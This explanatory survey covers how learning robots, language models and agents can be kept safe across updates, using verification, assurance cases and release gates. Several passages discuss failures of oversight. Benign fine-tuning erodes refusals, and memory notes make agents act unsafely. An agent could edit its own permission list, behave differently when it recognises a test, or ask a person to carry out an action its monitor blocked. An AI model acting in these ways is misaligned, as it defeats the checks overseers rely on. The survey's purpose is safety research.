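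Few tests use imperfect sensors. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) describes a robot whose shield suppresses movements towards obstacles. In simulation with ideal sensors, switching the shield on raised the share of collision-free runs from 32% to 92%. With noisy sensors, the robot did better if it had also trained with a mild version of the shield.

A developer can allow for small errors with a wider margin. If a distance reading may be wrong by 5 centimetres, the rover can brake 5 centimetres earlier. No margin helps if the system fails to detect a person. If the shield and the learner share a camera, the same glare can cause the learner to propose a dangerous action and the shield to approve it.

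Continual learning can undermine a shield that gets its information from a vision network. If an update retrains that network, the shield's inputs change even though its code and proof stay the same, so the learner becomes part of the safety mechanism. The developer can avoid this by giving the shield a separate, frozen vision network or a simpler sensor such as a laser scanner. Otherwise every update to the vision network needs the same scrutiny as a change to the shield itself.

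## Updates to large pre-trained models and agents

Unlike shields, the other methods need a verifier, or at least useful bounds, for the network itself. This is a problem for systems built on a large pre-trained model, such as a language model or a robot policy that contains one. Engineers usually fine-tune such models (train them further on a smaller dataset) rather than train them from scratch, and each round of fine-tuning after deployment is an update.

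### The size limit of verifiers

VNN-COMP is the best guide to the limit. In this yearly competition, verifiers try to prove or refute the same properties on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on five of the benchmarks.

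| Network | Weights | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small photograph | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16, a classifier for larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Most ACAS Xu queries now take seconds, whereas in 2017 Reluplex took 50 hours on one of them. The winner settled every query about the largest network in the table, so the number of weights is not the only limit on verification. But each of those 18 proofs covers only slight changes to the pixels of a single photograph.

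The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries. That result calls for some caution because the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong, and this benchmark contains hardly any false properties that could expose an unsound verifier.

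Transformers are the design behind language models. They are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and verifiers have to replace each product with simpler linear bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from a standard upper bound. For two numbers q and k between −1 and 1, it is

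$$qk \le q - k + 1.$$

At q = −1 and k = 1, both sides equal −1, so the bound is exact. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is again −1, but the bound is 3. A second linear bound, k − q + 1, is exact at the second point but equals 3 at the first. Liu and colleagues combine the two bounds and get tighter results on most of their tests, which used small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a reduced language model. They still describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

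Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools keep all their matrices on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the work between two processors. One method halved peak memory for a network with a single wide hidden layer, but loosened a bound by almost 800 units on a deeper network. A second method reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds. With either method, a complete search can still take exponentially long in the worst case.

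The robot policy that Wang and colleagues trained contains a language model with about two billion weights, roughly 26,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers, and faster hardware alone won't make up for that difference.

### Harmless training data can weaken safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new data are ordinary and harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites this result and several later confirmations. One explanation, which Guan and colleagues developed in 2025, is that a few unusual examples have gradients that conflict with the model's safety training. If these examples were the only cause, developers could solve the problem by filtering the data.

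Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on two open models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion. They fine-tuned each model on everyday instructions and answers, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests from a standard test set. They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank change that is added to them. A change of rank r is a sum of r matrices, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. They used r = 32. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance for Llama-3.1-8B.

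| Model before fine-tuning | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| After 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| After about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Extra safety training brought the starting rate of compliance with harmful requests to zero but gave little protection after that. Filtering the training examples didn't solve the problem either. After training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, the released model still complied with 53% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on how Guo and colleagues measured conflict. The rate was 76% with random examples.

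The full fine-tuning was probably harsh, though. After 100 examples, the released model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 69% to 55%, while the LoRA version stayed at 68%. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found only "comparatively modest" damage from ordinary harmless data in its setting. The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up, so a developer has to measure it for each update. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input.

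The damage seems to lie near the output. Guo and colleagues restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing by copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one. The title of another 2026 paper, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, describes the same pattern, in which the model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. This may be why repair takes so few examples. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

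That is encouraging for a developer who runs the test after every update. But the repair is itself an update, and a score of 0% on a test set is not a proof. The results also may not hold for much larger models.

### Proofs about the update itself

With large pre-trained models, a developer can prove facts about an update without being able to prove anything about the resulting behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a trusted model and wants to keep the new weights secret, while an auditor wants to know that the company changed the model only in a permitted way.

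The original developer publishes a commitment to the old weights, a short code that binds the developer to them without revealing them. The company does the same for the new weights. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify a statement about the two sets of weights without learning anything else about them. The statement can limit the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes), its rank, or the number of weights that differ.

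The rank check turns each weight matrix into a polynomial in x and y, with the weights as coefficients. If a change has rank 8, its polynomial is a sum of eight products, each a polynomial in x times a polynomial in y. The company commits to these factors. The auditor's software then picks a random point, and the company opens all the values there. If the change has a higher rank, its polynomial differs from the sum of products, and for matrices of up to 4,096 rows and columns the two agree at a random point with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

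Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. The 1.7-megabyte proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The prototype accepted all 48 attention matrices under a rank limit of 8 and rejected them under a limit of 4. It simulates part of the cryptography, so the timings are only a rough guide.

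The check on update size looks weaker than the reported results suggest. It gives every weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and requires 40 such sums to stay below a threshold. In the test, it rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size. But under the published formula and settings, the threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted size, and a sum for one of these updates would typically be about 1.5 times the permitted size. The check should therefore have passed about 87% of these updates. The checks on rank and on the number of changed weights don't use this formula.

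### A small change can reverse a decision

Even a flawless proof of this kind covers only the weights. Suppose the last layer of a robot's policy computes scores for "stop" and "go" from two internal numbers, which are 10 and 2 for a scene with a pedestrian.

| | Weights for "stop" | Weights for "go" | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
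| Small update | 0.54 and 1.00 | 0.56 and 1.00 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Large update | 5.60 and 6.00 | 5.50 and 6.00 | 68 | 67 |

The small update changes two weights by 0.06 each. Its size is 0.085, about 5% of the size of the original weights, and its rank is 1. It could meet a tight limit of any of the three kinds, yet the robot now drives on. The large update is more than 100 times as large but changes no decisions, because it raises both scores equally in every scene.

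In the LoRA experiments, an auditor could have correctly certified that the update to Llama-3.1-8B had a rank of at most 32, even though the updated model complied with 44.8% of the harmful requests.

A strict enough limit on size would prevent the reversal above. "Stop" leads by 1, and no update smaller than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.069$$

can overcome that lead. Finding a limit that works for every relevant input is the job of the safe-region methods. The two kinds of proof could therefore work together: one would show that every network in a region is safe, and the other that the secret new weights lie inside it. For language models, the first proof exists only for small classifiers trained on the output of a frozen model. Shang and colleagues accept that their method constrains the parameters and leaves behaviour to other tests.

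Cryptography can also establish which model produced an answer. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves in under 25 seconds that an output came from GPT-2 with the weights the provider committed to. This would stop a provider from quietly substituting an unapproved version, though the approved version could still give a bad answer.

Developers may be able to prove some of a model's behaviour by checking parts of the model separately. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that handles one narrow task and uses a solver to check claims about that part over a finite set of inputs. A developer could repeat this check after an update for the most important tasks, but it wouldn't cover inputs outside the set.

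### Properties that resist formalisation

Even if a verifier could handle a large language model, the developer would still have to give it a specification. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is a poor guide to writing one, because it only has to set ranges for five measured inputs. A rule that the model must be honest would need a precondition that covers any question in any language. Its postcondition would presumably require the model to say what it believes, so there would have to be an agreed way to read beliefs from weights and activations. The rule would also have to cover answers that are true but misleading.

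Current proofs about text do not involve meaning. Liu and colleagues represent each word as a list of numbers and require the classifier's output to stay the same when those numbers move by a small distance. They intend this to cover swaps between synonyms. The proof does not show whether a given synonym lies within that distance, or whether a word with a different meaning does too.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Since nobody can list all the harmful answers, they use a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator to label them, and their bound applies only to the answers labelled harmful. They also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This assumption works for a robot that has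 hit an obstacle, but it would not work for honesty, because a false sentence followed by "that is a common myth" is an honest answer.

The bounds they prove without statistical uncertainty are lower bounds. The method finds some harmful answers and adds up their probabilities, so if the total is 0.1%, the true probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.1%. A lower bound can justify rejecting an update but never approving one. To get an upper bound, the developer has to sample answers. If 10,000 random answers are all harmless, the standard formula gives an upper bound of about 0.05% with 99% confidence, for that one prompt and model version.

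Rules about actions are much easier to write down. For example, a robot's arm must move slower than a set speed when a person is within a metre, or an agent must not delete files outside its project folder. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a browser or a payment service. Temporal logic can express rules about order, as it did for the loading zone. One such rule is that a person must approve any payment before the agent makes it.

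A shield outside the model can enforce these rules on every tool call or motor command. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* similarly verifies the deterministic code around a language model rather than the model itself. Harmful content is still difficult to specify. A rule can restrict whom an agent may email, but there is no agreed formula for determining whether the email is deceptive.

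### Agents that change without new weights

An agent can also learn by storing notes on past tasks, rewriting its own instructions or saving code for later use. None of this changes the weights, so a proof about them still holds but is no longer informative about the agent's behavior. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts research by which part of the agent changes, such as its memory, skills or workflow. The attacks it lists include dormant entries in an agent's memory and backdoors in its saved skills.

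Agents can become less safe as they learn, even without an attacker. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and let them store notes on what they learned. The models' weights stayed frozen, but for each new task the agent retrieved the three most relevant notes and added them to its input. When the agents were then tested on harmful tasks, unsafe behaviour rose with all seven language models on all three test sets. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

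Longer inputs can also degrade a model, so Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment that replaced the notes with filler text of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the notes and 38% with the filler, close to its original 37%, so the increase came from the notes' content. In the cases they examined by hand, most of the harmless notes described how to get things done, which made the agent more likely to act when it should have refused. Adding notes about past refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless tasks.

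In principle, a proof that covered every possible memory would still hold after such changes, as would a proof that covered every possible terrain estimate for the four-legged robot. But a memory can be any text that fits in the input, whereas a terrain estimate is a short list of numbers with known limits.

Saved code is easier to check than saved advice because a program has a precise meaning. An agent's developer could require tests, or even a formal proof, before a new program enters the agent's library. There is no such test for a note like "skip the confirmation page, it only slows things down", though it may do as much damage as a faulty program.

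In 2026, the two robot fleets described earlier learned by changing their weights, while Zhao and colleagues' agents changed only their memory. These are research systems, so they don't show how common each kind of learning is in commercial products. *Physical AI* treats training and memory as separate ways of learning from the same recorded experience, and it requires new weights to be validated before release. The results on memory suggest that new notes need a similar check, especially since an agent may write a note after every task.

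External limits on tool use still hold after an agent's memory or weights change, provided the agent can't alter the limits. An agent that writes code may have access to the computer that stores its permission list. If it can edit that list, or the program that enforces it, a single saved script could remove the protection without changing any weights.

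## Safety arguments and release decisions for a changing system

A proof, a test result or a shield supports only part of the claim that a system is safe. To get approval, a developer has to combine them into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After an update, the developer has to work out how much of that argument still holds, and somebody has to decide whether to release the new version.

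### What an assurance case contains

Developers usually draw an assurance case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that a robot will not hit anyone in a particular warehouse. Narrower claims are below it, with an argument for why the main claim follows from them. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a proof or a test report, or in an assumption, for example that the floor stays dry.

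*Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a stricter kind of safety argument called Assurance 2.0. The developer must look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. For a network that detects people, one defeater is that nobody in the test recordings was kneeling. The developer must either refute each defeater with evidence or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

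An argument is valid if its main claim follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Nobody can be certain that they are all true, so Varadarajan and colleagues estimate how likely each claim is to be false and add up these doubts from the bottom of the tree of claims to the top. Ten claims with a doubt of 1% each leave a doubt of 10% about the claim they support. Adding is cautious because, if the separate estimates are right, the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed their sum.

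Some evidence deserves more weight than other evidence. One of their measures, for evidence E and claim C, is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Evidence does not support a claim if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A test that almost any network would pass therefore adds almost no support, even if it contains a million examples.

### One update, followed through the case

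Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second. A camera network reports people ahead, and a fixed program then applies the brakes, which start to act within half a second and slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The robot needs

$$2 \times 0.5 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 2 \text{ metres}$$

and 1.5 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.25 metres in that time. So if the network reports everyone by the time they are 5 metres away, the robot stops with 0.75 metres to spare, and the developer can prove this for every speed up to the maximum.

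The proof assumes that the network makes the report. Nobody can prove that for a large camera network, so the developer tests it on 4,603 recorded approaches. If it misses none of them, the test supports 99% confidence that it misses fewer than one approach in 1,000. (With 100 approaches a day, that could still mean a miss every ten days, so a real robot would also need another sensor.)

Then the warehouse adds a night shift, and the network starts to miss people in dim light. Engineers retrain it.

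| Claim | Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if the network reports the person | Braking proof | Still holds |
| The brakes slow the robot as the proof assumes | Tests on the warehouse floor | Still holds |
| The brakes act within half a second of the person coming into range | Timing measurements | Probably holds if the network's size and computer are the same, but is cheap to check |
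| The network misses fewer than one approach in 1,000 | 4,603 recorded approaches | Lapsed: test the new network |
| The recordings resemble the warehouse | Survey of lighting, clothing and layout | Lapsed when the night shift began: make new recordings |

The braking proof is still correct because it doesn't depend on the network's weights, but it guarantees nothing about a person whom the network fails to report. The overall argument remains valid, but nobody knows any longer whether all its premises are true.

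Running the new network on the old recordings takes only computer time, but the result counts as independent evidence only if the engineers kept those recordings out of the training data and didn't use them to choose between candidate networks. It is also weak evidence about the night shift. If a network that works at night has a 95% probability of passing the daylight test, and one that fails at night has a 90% probability, a pass barely changes the odds that the network works at night. The developer needs about 4,600 new approaches in dim light. If the network misses two of them, the upper limit at the same confidence is 1.8 misses per 1,000, which is too high to support the claim.

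The developer could retrain the network again or slow the robot down at night. At 1 metre per second, the robot and the person together cover 2.25 metres before the robot stops, so a report at 3 metres would be early enough. The braking proof already covers that speed. The developer would then only have to show that the network rarely misses people within 3 metres, which is probably easier.

Software can do some of this bookkeeping. Varadarajan and colleagues simulated a programmer adding a logging library with a known security flaw. Their tools detected the changed file, reran only the analyses that depended on it and found that a security property no longer held. They attached a defeater to the matching claim. This saves a lot of work with ordinary code, where most analyses don't depend on most files. But almost every test result for a neural network depends on the one file that holds its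 weights. The tools could still show that the evidence is out of date, but they couldn't reduce the amount of testing.

### Reusing part of the case

In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Assured Autonomy programme, which sought ways to keep assuring a learning system while it is in use. Several groups have since tried to work out what this would involve in practice.

A group at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the assurance case of a learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Under current practice, a retrained model has to go through all six stages again. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed repeating only the stages that a change affects. They call this transfer assurance, after transfer learning, in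 which engineers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain a few layers.

Before the system enters service, and once the safety case is complete, the developer goes through the case's assumptions and builds a monitor for each one that might stop being true. In one example, an object classifier with 87% accuracy is acceptable because the system meets the object only once every ten hours, so it makes about one mistake every 77 hours. If the system starts to meet the object every two hours, it will make a mistake about every 15 hours, even though the network hasn't changed. A monitor that counts how often the network reports the object could detect this.

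Monitors of this kind have to get around the fact that a system in service usually can't tell whether its answers are right. Picardi and colleagues suggest several indirect checks:

- A moisture sensor can show when there is more fog than the road-sign classifier can cope with.
- Pedestrians do not vanish between two video frames, so if one does, the vision system has failed.
- A car that reads a 30-mile-an-hour sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway has probably misread it.
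- On a farm drone with a six-channel camera, tests might show that when three particular channels agree, a fourth agrees 98% of the time. A drop in that rate is a warning.

When a monitor raises an alarm, or an engineer wants to improve the model, people assess how the change affects the case. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this, because it requires understanding why each monitor exists. The assessors may restrict where the system operates, as with the slower robot at night, or order retraining. If they order retraining, they plan it together with the new evidence, so that the engineers change as little as possible of what the old evidence covers. Engineers also need to update the monitors. For example, the 98% figure no longer applies if they retrain the network for one of the drone's channels.

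Freezing layers preserves only some of the safety evidence when a model is retrained. Records of how people collected and labelled the old data remain valid, and so do tests of what the frozen layers compute. But the retrained layers turn the frozen layers' output into a decision, so every test of the final output has to be run again. A safe weight region or a renewed certificate could fill part of this gap by showing that a particular property still holds. Picardi and colleagues had no such method in 2023. They report no experiment and state that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn step by step.

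### Regenerating the argument

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents the Continuous Assurance Framework, which links each claim in a safety argument to the model and verification result that support it. When engineers copy results into the argument by hand, they make mistakes and fall behind, so the argument ends up describing an older version of the system. The framework has phases for design, operation and later changes, but Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design phase.

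Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It visits four points in a fixed order and measures radiation. Above one radiation threshold it slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for people to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores its operator's commands. The researchers used FDR4, which examines every possible sequence of events in a model of the controller, to show, for instance, that the part that switches modes can never get stuck. They used PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

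A plugin connects PRISM to the assurance case. When an engineer saves the properties file, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a new argument with one claim per property. Engineers still have to manually link the FDR4 results and label the claims that need monitoring. As described, the plugin reacts only to the properties file, so a change to the model alone wouldn't start it.

The plugin also can't check whether the numbers in the model are right. Suppose a patrol has four moves, each with a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone, so the risk for the whole patrol is 3.9%. If a retrained navigation network doubles the risk per move, the patrol's risk rises to 7.8%, but PRISM will still report 3.9% until somebody measures the new risk per move and enters it. The framework leaves learned components to future work, and the test data for the warehouse's camera network would pose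 the same problem.

Regenerating the argument is useful because it keeps the argument consistent with the files, but it does not catch errors in the formulas, so a person still has to read them. For example, one property is supposed to guarantee that the robot always switches to its cautious mode when radiation reaches the warning level. The formula in the paper requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is in that mode at least once while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored nine warnings and reacted to the tenth would satisfy it.

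In the planned later phases, a monitor would reopen a claim when an assumption fails or when confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 95%. After an update, the tools would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers would then renew the evidence in an order based on its cost and its importance to safety.

### A Navy system that retrains itself

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) presents a framework designed for the US Navy that includes retraining. It is intended for cameras that track activity on aircraft carrier decks, where conditions differ from those in any training set. Several networks classify each image, and a manager component combines their answers, giving more weight to those it rates as more trustworthy. Other components compare incoming images with the training data, retrain the networks, predict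 future performance and certify that the system will continue to meet its requirements.

Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserved set only if it meets the safety and performance standards. The reserved set must also either fail those standards or, if a setting allows it, perform worse than the active set. Another setting determines whether a person must approve the replacement.

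The tests of the framework used small pictures of handwritten digits, rotated by various angles, not pictures of ship decks. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees correctly classified every test image rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. In the main test, the system started with rotations of up to 20 degrees and then received images at increasingly large angles. Retraining made no significant difference when the images changed quickly. When they changed slowly, retraining kept accuracy higher for longer if new images replaced the old training data fast enough. The paper gives the fast change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20, so it is unclear how much they differed. Each result is an average of three runs.

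The monitoring results are more encouraging. As the angle increased, new images matched the training data less, and the manager's confidence fell along with accuracy. Images in service come without correct answers, so confidence has to stand in for accuracy. This is risky in a system that also labels part of its own training data. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that adapts to the rotation step by step could become confident in wrong answers.

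Goodman and colleagues measured accuracy on the incoming images, not on images at the original angles, so the results don't show how much the system forgot. They also left the predictor and the certifier for later work. Of the framework's three intended functions, monitoring worked in a simple test, retraining worked under some conditions, and certification remains untested.

### Who decides on release

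In the York process, people assess each change, while one setting in the Navy framework can remove the person altogether. Several designs give software part of the decision, whether or not regulators would accept that.

The strictest rule would require a proof before every change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, follows this rule. It is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment and a quantity it should maximise. It makes a change only after proving that changing now is better for maximising that quantity than continuing to search for alternatives.

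Some machines may rewrite themselves only after proving that the change will increase a chosen quantity, whereas updates within a safe weight region don't have to be useful. But this proof doesn't show that the rewrite is safe. If the quantity is the number of parcels delivered, a rewrite that makes a robot drive faster past people might qualify. The proof also depends on axioms about the environment, which nobody could write completely for a busy warehouse. And the machine must reject every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, which for a robot policy with billions of weights would probably be all of them.

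Self-certification is much more modest, though it sounds similar. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for a system that checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. The system carries descriptions of its own parts and of the conditions on which its certificate depends. For example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to the ground at least once a second. If its antenna fails, the aircraft works out that it can no longer meet this requirement. It may then find that only reception has failed and carry on, or it may have to make an emergency landing.

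Fisher and colleagues do not expect a system to renew its own certificate. That limit suits continual learning, because a robot can easily detect that its weights differ from the approved ones and go back to the old version, but it doesn't have the evidence to decide that the new weights are good enough.

### Release gates with fixed rules

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) goes further and lets Antahkarana, a program for running AI agents, adopt some changes to itself. Before adding a capability, the developer writes a set of automatic tests, called the gate, that the capability must pass. All earlier tests also run again, and a small set of rules stays the same from one release to the next.

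The central rule is that no action happens without permission. A component called the control ring uses a risk score to assess each action a model proposes. If it allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action alone, and the part of the program that acts on the outside world carries out only actions that have a token. Under another rule, the system can make its own policy stricter, but only a person can loosen it. In a demonstration, the system tightened its policy by lowering the risk score at which it alerts somebody from 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval.

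Soni checked the token rule on a simplified model of the program with 291 reachable states, and no state allowed an action without a token. He then broke the model on purpose, and the checker found a four-step way around the ring. Testing the checker like this is good practice, because a checker that approves everything would also have approved the original model. Over six more releases the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and Soni reports that the original six rules held throughout.

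The evidence for that is weaker than it appears, because the paper describes a complete check for only three of the six rules and counts three broken models for all six, although its method requires one per rule. An unchanged model will pass an unchanged check every time, so repeating the check is useful only if the model still matches the growing program. Soni tests this match by replaying records of the program's actions through the model, but the million records in the reported test were synthetic.

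More importantly, the model leaves out the learned component that produces the risk score. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the ring issues a token and the action goes ahead without breaking the token rule. The ring blocked all 432 attacks in a test with hidden malicious instructions. If future attacks resembled those, this result would support 95% confidence that fewer than 0.7% would succeed, but attackers can look for new kinds of attack.

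A later release also lets the system change its own capabilities. The gate adopts a change only if the new version gets more answers right, regardless of its confidence. In one run on real hardware, a small model improved from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had got worse. This is a sensible way to select improvements, but the gate should also require a margin that depends on the size of the test, because a new version that is only as good as the old one will score higher by luck in nearly half of all comparisons on fresh questions.

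The rule about strictness suits software agents better than vehicles. Blocking an email is usually safe, but a stricter policy that stops an aircraft from turning when another is straight ahead could cause a collision. A robot would need a proven fallback action, as in the Simplex design, before it could tighten its own rules unsupervised.

Soni acknowledges most of these limits. He calls the results self-graded and says the proofs cover only small models of the program's logic. He plans a challenge for outside attackers but reports no results from it. For now, the paper shows a disciplined way to run releases but leaves unproven whether a self-improving system stays safe.

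### What Gödel's reasoning rules out

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev that seems to cast doubt on whether systems that keep learning can be assured at all. Vassilev concludes that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against hostile prompts. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic and could be listed by a program, then some true statements cannot be proved from it.

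Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. A policy forbids some of them, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding a harmless sentence. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is correct. The argument then follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

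1. Pick a large number n. There are finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm this for some x. Then a program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and output the first x for which the checker accepts.
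3. That program is short. It contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed set of instructions. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. So a program far shorter than n bits outputs x, which contradicts the statement that the checker confirmed.

No checker can therefore confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true. But the statements concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a certain prompt, not whether the prompt is forbidden or whether a filter would stop it. The program in step 2 has to be able to tell which prompts are forbidden, and a program that can do that could also block them.

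The argument therefore does not show that the theorem implies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A robot that accepts only 100 fixed commands, all harmless, is a counterexample, because its guardrail is finite and no prompt gets past it. Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for prompts of limited length. In one of the two cases in that proof, the checker fails to confirm a false statement, but this is the correct result.

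Vassilev's practical advice is still good. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Attackers keep finding new prompts that work on chatbots, which is enough to support this advice without the argument from Gödel.

The result does not rule out proofs of narrow properties. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system, but this does not mean that any particular true statement lacks one. Reluplex's proofs of property 3 remain valid, and a complete verifier can still prove or disprove any such property of an ACAS Xu network, given enough time.

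*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide whether a fully general AI is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, over an unlimited range of situations. Rice's theorem applies to methods that must give the right answer for every possible program, whereas a developer needs a proof for only one program and can design that program to make the proof easy. The limit matters for an agent that writes and runs its own code, since no checker can separate all safe programs from all unsafe ones. But a checker can accept only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker is sound but incomplete, meaning that it will also reject some harmless programs.

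### Whether safety engineering has the theory it needs

Some people who study the risks of highly capable AI argue that safety engineering works for bridges and aircraft because engineers have a theory of how they fail. For example, engineers can calculate the load that breaks a beam and then build in a margin. No comparable theory predicts what a large network will do in situations unlike its tests, or how further training will change that. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An assurance case for such a system could therefore be complete and well organised without its evidence supporting its main claim.

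Safety engineers have noticed part of this problem. Fisher and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that certification usually assumes engineers can identify a finite list of hazards beforehand and that the list will stay the same for the life of the system. A system that learns can create hazards that weren't on the list.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) answer that argument indirectly in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They agree that large models are too big to verify and that many of the models' tasks are too open-ended to specify, so they don't want the safety argument to depend on the model. The model should supply capability, while a Simplex design limits its authority over the machine.

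Each component would have a contract that sets out the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. If an updated component still meets its contract, the rest of the system may not need checking again. In the warehouse, the contract might require the network to report people within 5 metres and miss fewer than one approach in 1,000. The retrained network must be shown to meet this contract again, but the braking proof can stay as it is. Zheng and colleagues also want a component to report when it is too uncertain to meet its guarantees, so that the robot can slow down.

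This is a convincing reply for machines whose possible harm engineers can describe in distances, speeds and forces. A robot arm that can't exceed a safe speed near people is less dangerous whatever its network has learned. But the contract for the camera network still rests on statistics from conditions like those in the tests, so the missing theory matters there too. The reply is much weaker for an agent that writes software or persuades people. Nobody can yet write a contract that covers all the harm such an agent could do, and the agent may get around the contract in a way its writers didn't consider, such as asking a person to carry out an action that its monitor blocked.

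## What regulators allow to change after approval

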